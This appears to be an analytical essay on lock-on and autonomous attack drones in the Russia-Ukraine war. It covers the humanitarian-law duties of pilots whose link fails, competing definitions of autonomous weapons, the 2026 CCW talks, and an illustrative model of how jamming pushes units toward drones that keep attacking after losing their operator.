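A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 m per second. During an 18-second drone flight, a car that is 250 m from the target when the pilot locks on can reach it by impact. During an 80-second flight, a car can do so from 1.1 km away. A basic FPV camera with a 90-degree view shows enough of the road in either case, unless trees or houses hide it, but distant cars span a few pixels at most. Zooming in helps the pilot identify the target but leaves surrounding traffic out of the frame. At 2,000 m, a 10-degree view shows only about 175 m on each side of the target.

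The pilot may also have a choice of weapon. If the truck is on a village street and the crew has a fiber-optic drone ready, using it would be a feasible precaution, because the pilot could probably abort almost until impact. If the truck is alone in a field, using the fiber-optic drone would protect hardly anyone. States usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a crew with no fiber left doesn't have to give up every strike. Ukraine's argument that jamming leaves it little choice therefore has some legal weight, but it can't justify an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive.

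### A car pulls alongside

Suppose a pilot marks a military supply truck parked on an empty village street when the drone is 450 m away. The link drops at once. Eight seconds later, a civilian car pulls up beside the truck. The drone is now 250 m away, ten seconds from impact.

If the pilot has lost both commands and video, he doesn't know about the car, so nothing has "become apparent" to him. His legal responsibility then depends on the choice he made eight seconds earlier. If the street had been quiet, he and his commander probably broke no rule, even if everyone in the car dies. But if they had watched cars stop by the truck about every three minutes, they should have considered, before locking on, the roughly 10 percent chance that another would arrive during an 18-second flight.

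If the pilot has lost the command link but still has video, he can watch the car arrive and may be unable to do anything about it, like a Javelin gunner who sees the same thing through his sight. But a lost link sometimes comes back, so an abort command may still get through. The ICRC's study of customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice, calls for doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. For a drone pilot, that should include sending the abort command until impact. He gives up that chance if he locks on and then turns to his next drone, and his effort is pointless if the drone ignores late commands.

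Suppose the link returns with five seconds left. The pilot has to decide whether the expected harm is excessive, and there is no formula for this. If the truck is carrying food and he can see a family in the car, he should almost certainly abort. If the truck is carrying air defense missiles about to be used, a reasonable commander might continue. But the missiles can explode when the drone hits them, which adds to the expected harm.

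The car's arrival could also confuse the tracker. If the lock shifts to the car and the drone hits it instead of the truck, the pilot hasn't deliberately attacked civilians. But a crew that knew its tracker often jumped between vehicles shouldn't have used it on a street with traffic.

A default setting that broke off the attack if the link failed more than five seconds before impact would have spared the car, but it would also have spared the truck on all the days when no car came. Whoever chose the setting shares responsibility for the result, and that may not have been the pilot, who perhaps never saw it. An officer who orders every drone in his brigade to continue attacking after losing the link has arguably helped plan each of their attacks, so Article 57 should apply to him too.

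Criminal guilt is harder to establish. The protocol treats an indiscriminate attack as a grave breach if the attacker knew that it would cause excessive civilian harm, and that knowledge would be difficult to prove against a pilot who saw an empty street. States have a separate duty under Article 36 to review new weapons before adopting them. If a workshop later changes the drone's default, the review may be of little use in assessing the version that flies.

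### Which weapons count as autonomous

The ICRC classifies a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It says in its paper that autonomy in navigation, or in "locking on" to pre-defined targets, doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous. The definition therefore excludes a TFL-1 drone chasing a tank that the pilot marked, but it covers a V2U that searches for any tank, if the V2U's software works as reported.

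The ICRC makes this distinction because the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to limit others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

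A pilot can check that the bus is carrying soldiers before locking on, but they may get off during an 80-second flight. A person's status can change even faster, since a soldier whom the pilot has marked may surrender just after the link fails. The ICRC's proposed ban probably wouldn't cover that strike, because a human chose the target, so it would have to be handled under existing law.

*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, similarly defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input." The pilot's mark is human input, so ordinary lock-on seems to fall outside this definition, although the statement doesn't discuss it. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes such weapons as firing without a human operator's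 approval or review. One glance at a software suggestion might count as approval, but it falls far short of the "meaningful human control" the organization wants.

The press doesn't always distinguish locked-on drones from autonomous weapons. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) lists drones whose AI takes over for the last 500 m as an example of AI in warfare. Those drones aren't autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition if a pilot has marked the target.

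Governments negotiated their own definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human has set the target's parameters, so telling a drone to attack "tanks" wouldn't exempt it.

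In September 2026 the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained how the group understood its final wording. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, he distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers had selected themselves, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system chooses. Only the second case clearly falls under the definition.

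This line differs slightly from the one between lock-on and machine target selection. If planners send a drone to a row of bombers they have identified and its software picks one, the drone may fall outside the governments' definition because the planners chose the group. A V2U searching a district for any tank would meet the definition. The attack on the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify, because the attackers chose the gas station but the software was reportedly meant to choose which propane tank to hit.

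The chair also said the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its purpose or primary function. That could matter for the Bumblebee, whose pilot still has to choose the target. Many advanced lock-on drones might count if "capable" covers anything they could do after a small software change, but they wouldn't if it covers only what they can do as their crews have configured them.

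Turkey argued for a narrower reading of human control at the same meeting. It said the text shouldn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, or rule out autonomous functions within limits a human had already authorized. That reading would give a drone wide latitude to finish a strike after losing its link.

### The 2026 talks in Geneva

The expert group adopted its report by consensus in September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* called the report non-binding but a possible step towards treaty negotiations. The report kept the requirement for human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August,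 the ICRC had asked states to keep those requirements.

According to the same account, 76 states favored moving to negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision that all the others support.

At a preparatory meeting later that month, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said each state should decide how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript. Austria argued that another round of discussion wouldn't settle anything and called for negotiations on a protocol, a binding addition to the convention. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. According to LB.ua, which cites the Guardian, Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were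 open to one, even though it was testing drones that choose their own targets.

The review conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. States gave the expert group two years to develop an international instrument but didn't agree that it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group can recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity.

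Even a binding protocol might do little to protect a car beside the targeted truck. Under the 2025 draft, autonomous weapons should have a means of timely deactivation, a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves, or both. If the final instrument keeps that measure but covers only weapons that select their own targets, it could require a V2U to disarm itself but still let an ordinary lock-on drone continue its attack after losing contact with its pilot.

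## Does battlefield pressure wear down cautious defaults?

The law doesn't specify whether a locked-on drone should break off or carry on when it loses its pilot, so armies, manufacturers and front-line workshops decide for themselves. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, writes as a weapons technology expert that she fears battlefield demands will push aside human decisions about targets. Applied to lost-link defaults, the worry has four steps:

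1. Jamming makes a cautious default expensive, because every drone that breaks off its attack is a lost strike.
2. Units whose drones carry on hit more targets.
3. Other units copy them, and so does the enemy.
4. The new default stays, even where jamming is light.

A cautious default here is any setting that ends the attack when the link fails, whether the drone falls, hovers or flies home. If all four steps hold, human control can shrink simply because each crew prefers the drone that hits more often, even if nobody decides to reduce it.

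### A hundred sorties

Made-up numbers help show how jamming affects the choice. Suppose a brigade flies 100 sorties and its pilots mark a target on each. A drone hits 60 percent of the time if the link holds and 50 percent if lock-on has to finish alone. In 3 percent of the runs that lock-on finishes alone, the pilot would have called off the strike if he could, perhaps because a car had pulled up. I'll call these wrongful strikes, though some would miss and not all would be unlawful.

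| Links lost | Hits if drones break off | Hits if drones carry on | Extra hits | Wrongful strikes if drones carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 59 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 31% | 41 | 57 | 16 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 18 | 53 | 35 | 2.1 |

In the top row, 90 drones keep their link and score 54 hits. The other ten lose it, and they add five hits if they continue the attack and none if they break off.

The middle row uses the share of sorties that Jajcay's team lost to enemy jamming. His team hit with 43 percent of its drones, close to the model's 41 percent, so a 60 percent hit rate with a working link is about right for a competent crew but far too high for an average one. The 3 percent is a guess, since there seem to be no public figures for how often pilots cancel a strike in its last seconds.

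Heavy jamming makes the cautious default look much worse, with 18 hits compared with 53 for drones that carry on after losing the link. But carrying on also causes more wrongful strikes as jamming increases. For every 100 lost links, it adds 50 hits and 3 wrongful strikes, a ratio of about 17 to 1 however heavy the jamming.

Small percentages also amount to many strikes because Ukraine builds so many drones. A Pentagon official cited in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* says Ukraine will build about 500,000 small FPV attack drones a month in 2026. If a tenth of them flew with lock-on under the heaviest jamming in the table, the model would give 17,500 extra hits and about 1,050 wrongful strikes a month.

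### When does more jamming justify the change?

If the ratio of hits to wrongful strikes stays the same, price is the obvious reason for a brigade to refuse lock-on under light jamming and want it under heavy jamming. When jamming cuts 10 percent of links, a brigade flying $500 drones spends $926 per hit without lock-on and $966 with a $70 lock-on module, so the module isn't worth buying. At 70 percent, it spends $2,778 per hit without lock-on and $1,075 with it. The costs are equal at about 14 percent. For the Shrike, which costs $2,000 with AI and $400 in the manual version, they are equal at about 83 percent.

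Weighing the harm changes the result. Suppose a commander thinks one wrongful strike is as bad as 20 hits are good. For every 100 lost links, letting the drones carry on gains 50 hits but does harm equivalent to losing 60, so he should keep the cautious default. More jamming strengthens the case for that default, because each additional lost link would add to the net harm if the drones carried on. If he thought a wrongful strike was only as bad as 10 hits are good, he should let them carry on, even under light jamming if the module was cheap enough.

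Jamming alone therefore doesn't justify the change for a commander who gives one wrongful strike more weight than about 17 hits. He could argue that hits have become more valuable because his country might lose the war. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, makes this argument from necessity in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." If each hit is worth twice as much, a wrongful strike that used to count as much as 20 hits now counts as much as ten, and the commander should switch.

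That is a coherent reason to change a default, but the change should lapse once the danger passes. The reason also doesn't override the rule on proportionality.

The ratio gets worse if jammers cut the link earlier. Suppose the 3 percent applies to the 18-second run described above, and that whatever makes a strike wrongful is equally likely to arise in any second. The share of wrongful strikes is then about 0.3 percent for a 2-second run and 13 percent for an 80-second run. Even if the hit rate stayed at 50 percent, carrying on would gain roughly 150 hits per wrongful strike on a 2-second run and four on an 80-second run.

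Armies could therefore set drones to finish an attack if the link fails in the last few seconds and break off if it fails earlier. Against a jammer with a range of 50 m, this setting would lose almost no hits compared with always carrying on.

### What did crews actually give up?

Ordinary FPV drones fell when they lost signal because of a hobby setting that was not meant to protect bystanders. Replacing it with lock-on is therefore weak evidence that soldiers abandoned a precaution they had once believed in. Camera drones such as the Mavic did have a cautious default, returning home, but their crews still have a selfish reason to keep it because they want the drone back.

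Fiber-optic drones are stronger evidence against the claim that battlefield pressure erodes cautious defaults. Under heavy jamming in 2025, both armies concentrated on drones controlled through a cable, which keeps the pilot in control, so jamming doesn't have to end human control. But they chose the cable for its simplicity, and the pilot's ability to abort was a side effect. If lock-on becomes a cheaper way to get the same hit, crews who care only about hits will have no reason to pay more to keep that ability.

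Several Ukrainian developers say they don't want to remove the human. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of Sine Engineering, which makes guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that his company isn't pursuing full autonomy. He cited reliability, saying that Tesla has spent ten years and colossal resources on self-driving without a product that people can be sure of.

Irina Terekh, chief executive of the weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that a human should make the final decision. Her company sometimes lets software perform certain stages alone while an operator watches and can intervene. The Fourth Law also wants a human to make the final decision, but its communications director, Maksym Savanevskyi, told LB.ua that it is no longer possible to stop the development of autonomous drones because their advantages are too great and Russia ignores limits.

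These refusals haven't hurt the companies much yet. Chulyk would have no objection if the software became reliable, and it is hard to know how long the others would keep refusing if a competitor had a better hit rate. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, hasn't given up on full autonomy, which he thinks could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". He told the Kyiv Independent that one-off demonstrations were already feasible but mass deployment was nowhere in sight.

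Expectations have also shifted quickly. The Kyiv Independent, probably writing in late 2025, saw no chance of Ukraine soon letting its deep-strike drones select their own targets, because they spend too much time over Russian cities. By July 2026, Fedorov was describing tests of a self-targeting drone in Crimea. Crimea is closer to the front than many deep-strike targets, so the prediction may still hold for Russian cities, but the tests show that the restraint could narrow considerably.

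### How a new default spreads

Copying is easiest to see on the Russian side. Bondar describes a recurring pattern in which engineers and volunteers build a weapon in a garage, soldiers try it, and the state pays to standardize and mass-produce whatever works. The Molniya followed this route. Private drone schools speed this up by quickly adding new models to their courses and passing pilots' complaints back to the engineers. Bondar attributes Russia's move toward autonomy to electronic warfare, the loss of satellite navigation and mass attrition, which supports the first step of the erosion claim.

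Ukraine has made fast copying an official aim. In March 2026 its defense ministry launched A1, a center for military AI, with British support. Fedorov said at the time that whoever gets through the innovation cycle faster wins a technological war, according to UNN's *Дрони, Middle Strike, Deep Strike і не тільки*. The center's tasks include studying combat data, predicting the enemy's actions and developing autonomous systems.

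Ukrainian units also choose many of their own weapons. As minister, Fedorov promoted an Amazon-style website where soldiers can buy weapons, and Kramer reports that it proved popular. Units earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange them for equipment, so a pilot who calls off a strike earns nothing. With 70 percent of links lost, the crew in the model could earn points for 53 hits if its drones continued their attacks after losing the link, but for only 18 if they broke off. That is a strong incentive to continue, even though some of the 53 hits would go unconfirmed for lack of video.

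This system leaves the choice to people who see a missed strike immediately but may never learn about a wrongful one, so step 3 is plausible even if every commander wants to protect civilians.

Jamming creates demand for drones that can complete an attack without their operator. Lock-on nevertheless spread slowly in 2024, when jamming was already severe, because the early software often worked badly and crews don't adopt drones that miss their targets.

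The reported 2024 test near Bakhmut fits this explanation. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy's company put its drones in what it called "Terminator Mode" and hasn't repeated the trial. According to UNITED24 Media, the ten drones hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. Even if each target took only one drone, about three in ten drones succeeded, roughly the rate skilled pilots achieve by hand. The company may have stopped for ethical or political reasons, but the result also gave other units little reason to copy the test.

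Step 4, that the new default stays when jamming eases, is the hardest to check. Hornet crews keep using lock-on despite their unusually good link, but that link can drop in a dive, so this isn't a clean test. A better test would be whether crews in a quiet sector with a reliable link still set their drones to ignore link loss.

### Reasons other than jamming

Ukraine is short of soldiers. Its front-line units operate at 50 to 60 percent of authorized strength, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, and some are down to 30 percent. Russia's elite Rubicon drone unit has worsened the shortage by hunting drone pilots. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week.

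A shortage of pilots is a poor explanation for the use of lock-on. An FPV drone takes about 400 seconds to fly 10 km at 90 km/h, so lock-on that takes over for the last 18 seconds saves the pilot less than 5 percent of his flying time. Lock-on does more to ease the shortage by shortening training. Machine target selection could save far more labor, because one operator could launch many drones and leave them to search.

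The danger to pilots can encourage either remote piloting or autonomy. Fedorov wants operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, which would get them away from Rubicon but keep a human at the controls, if the link is good enough. His ultimate objective, according to The Cipher Brief, is full autonomy. Better radios and cables would reduce the need for autonomy to overcome jamming, but militaries could still want it to save manpower.

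Speed matters most in air defense. The Cipher Brief describes the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without a human approving each intercept. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could get people killed, and a mistaken shot at an object in the air is usually less dangerous than one at a car. This automation would make sense even without jamming.

The Cipher Brief also raises the concern that human control could become nominal because the software finds more targets than people can properly check. Its example is Avengers, a Ukrainian system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video. Spending two minutes on each would take 400 hours, or ten people working 40-hour weeks, which an army could staff if it wanted to. A pilot who has ten seconds to accept or reject a suggestion has a much harder job, and hiring more analysts wouldn't make it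 easier.

Companies have commercial reasons to promote autonomy. Channel 24 reported that by April 2026, more than 200 Ukrainian firms were developing or making drones with AI, and the military was using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision at the front. The state also offers grants for AI projects. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that a company has to be competitive and that AI-enabled software "sounds really cool and sexy". Marketing can help spread autonomy and also make it look more widespread than it is.

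Cheap chips may have mattered as much as jamming. Bondar's team identified 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems, most of them ordinary commercial electronics. More than half of the components, and 57 percent of the processors, came from American companies. In the model, a $70 module pays for itself once jamming cuts about 14 percent of links, while the more expensive Shrike does so only at 83 percent. If jamming stays at 50 percent, a drop from the Shrike's price to $70 makes lock-on worth its cost.

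### Ukraine's argument over autonomous weapons

As defense minister, Fedorov made the most ambitious case for autonomous weapons. "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons," he said in Kramer's *Enter the killer robots*, arguing that countries with them will be safe. He expects robots to do all the fighting eventually, leaving no soldiers in the zone where drones can kill anyone who moves. In the meantime, he wanted to raise Russian casualties from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000, a level he thought would halt the invasion.

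When Kramer raised the objections of human rights groups, Fedorov answered that "the risks are not as high as you think." His aides said the technology mostly identified military equipment rather than soldiers. That focus on equipment is a safeguard as long as it lasts, because it is easier to tell a tank from a tractor than a soldier from a farmer.

Fedorov's strongest argument is that drones can save Ukrainian soldiers. If a drone can hold off an assault that would otherwise take ten infantrymen to stop, there is a strong case for not sending those men. But a remotely piloted drone can save them too, so his argument for replacing infantry with machines is much stronger than his argument for letting the machines choose their targets.

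Much of the resistance from Ukrainian commanders also had nothing to do with human control. The sharpest public dispute began after a unit called Skala lost four armored vehicles in an assault near Pokrovsk. Serhii Sternenko, by then an adviser to Fedorov, called such treatment of soldiers a crime. Skala replied that it had taken the risk to save comrades who needed backup, and that Sternenko should enlist if he knew a better way. Some commanders thought the minister's plans ignored conditions in the trenches. Others welcomed him, including Kyrylo Veres of the K-2 brigade, who said, "we don't have to explain anything."

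The dispute reached the top of the government in July 2026, when Zelensky dismissed Fedorov. In KANW's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* (2026), Fedorov accuses Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, of blocking modernization. Zelensky said the two men couldn't work together unless he mediated. After street protests, he fired Syrskyi too.

Fedorov said his dismissal could slow the changes but not stop them. He also said that drones and other technological weapons rose from 60 to 90 percent of the weapons procurement budget during his six months in office. In a July poll, 72 percent of Ukrainians opposed his firing. Many of them probably wanted more drones and fewer dead soldiers, so the poll is weak evidence of support for machine target selection.

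Ukraine's official position is more cautious than Fedorov's. UNITED24 Media reports that defense ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets in the final stages of interception. According to the same article, Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. The ministry may allow exceptions for tests such as those in Crimea, and perhaps for interceptors such as the Octopus, but it hasn't published clear limits.

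Danylo Tsvok, who runs the A1 center, also defends keeping a human involved. In LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026), he calls AI Ukraine's asymmetric answer to Russia's greater numbers, but says the question isn't how to reach 100 percent autonomy. His position still allows lock-on and software that suggests targets to a pilot.

Hoskins thinks the human in the loop is an illusion because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software. He also thinks that even a pilot who disagrees with the AI and proves to be right ultimately changes nothing. The pressure is real, especially for a tired pilot with a blurry picture. But the pilot's judgment can still change the outcome, because a pilot who sees that the "tank" is a tractor and turns away saves the farmer's life.

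Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, welcomes the technology but fears where it leads. In 2024 he praised the lock-on module he had taken from a captured Russian drone. In TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*, he warns that "humanity is losing control" of AI in warfare, though he calls this a subjective opinion.

### Has anyone restored a cautious default?

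There is no well-documented public case of a brigade changing its drones' settings after an accident, but a brigade could do so without telling anyone. Friendly fire is the most likely reason for such a change, because a brigade whose drone hits its own soldiers learns about it and has a strong reason to prevent another accident. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that a system error on a long autonomous flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians, but he didn't describe an actual accident.

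When a drone kills civilians on the enemy's side of the front, the crew gets much less feedback. The crew may have lost the video before impact, and the survivors can't complain to the brigade. Russia kept developing the V2U after civilian casualties, according to Bondar. Russia's apparent retreat from automated guidance on the Lancet isn't good evidence of caution, because the feature had also performed badly.

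Ukraine has faced outside pressure over long-range drones that strayed into Finland and the Baltic states. They were flying to targets in Russia when, according to Ukrainian officials, Russian electronic warfare diverted them. One hit a power station chimney near Narva, Estonia. Forsal.pl's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość* reports that an Estonian colonel, Kiviselg, said his side had advised Ukraine to choose other attack corridors.

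The political damage grew in May. A drone crashed near an oil storage site in Latvia, and the resulting crisis ended with the prime minister announcing her resignation, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*. Days later, a NATO fighter shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia. Ukraine apologized to Finland and Latvia.

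New corridors would make the flights safer but wouldn't change what the drones do when lost. A cautious default could make a drone ditch in the sea when its satellite position no longer matches its other sensors, but Ukraine would lose some strikes. Finland's armed forces estimated that Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones toward the eastern Gulf of Finland in one week in late March. If a tenth of them had met enough interference to trigger this setting, Ukraine would have given up about 250 attacks to prevent far fewer strays.

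It isn't clear whether Ukraine changed its routes, its settings or neither. Drones were still straying months later. On 11 November, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reported that at least four had entered Baltic airspace overnight and that NATO had again scrambled jets.
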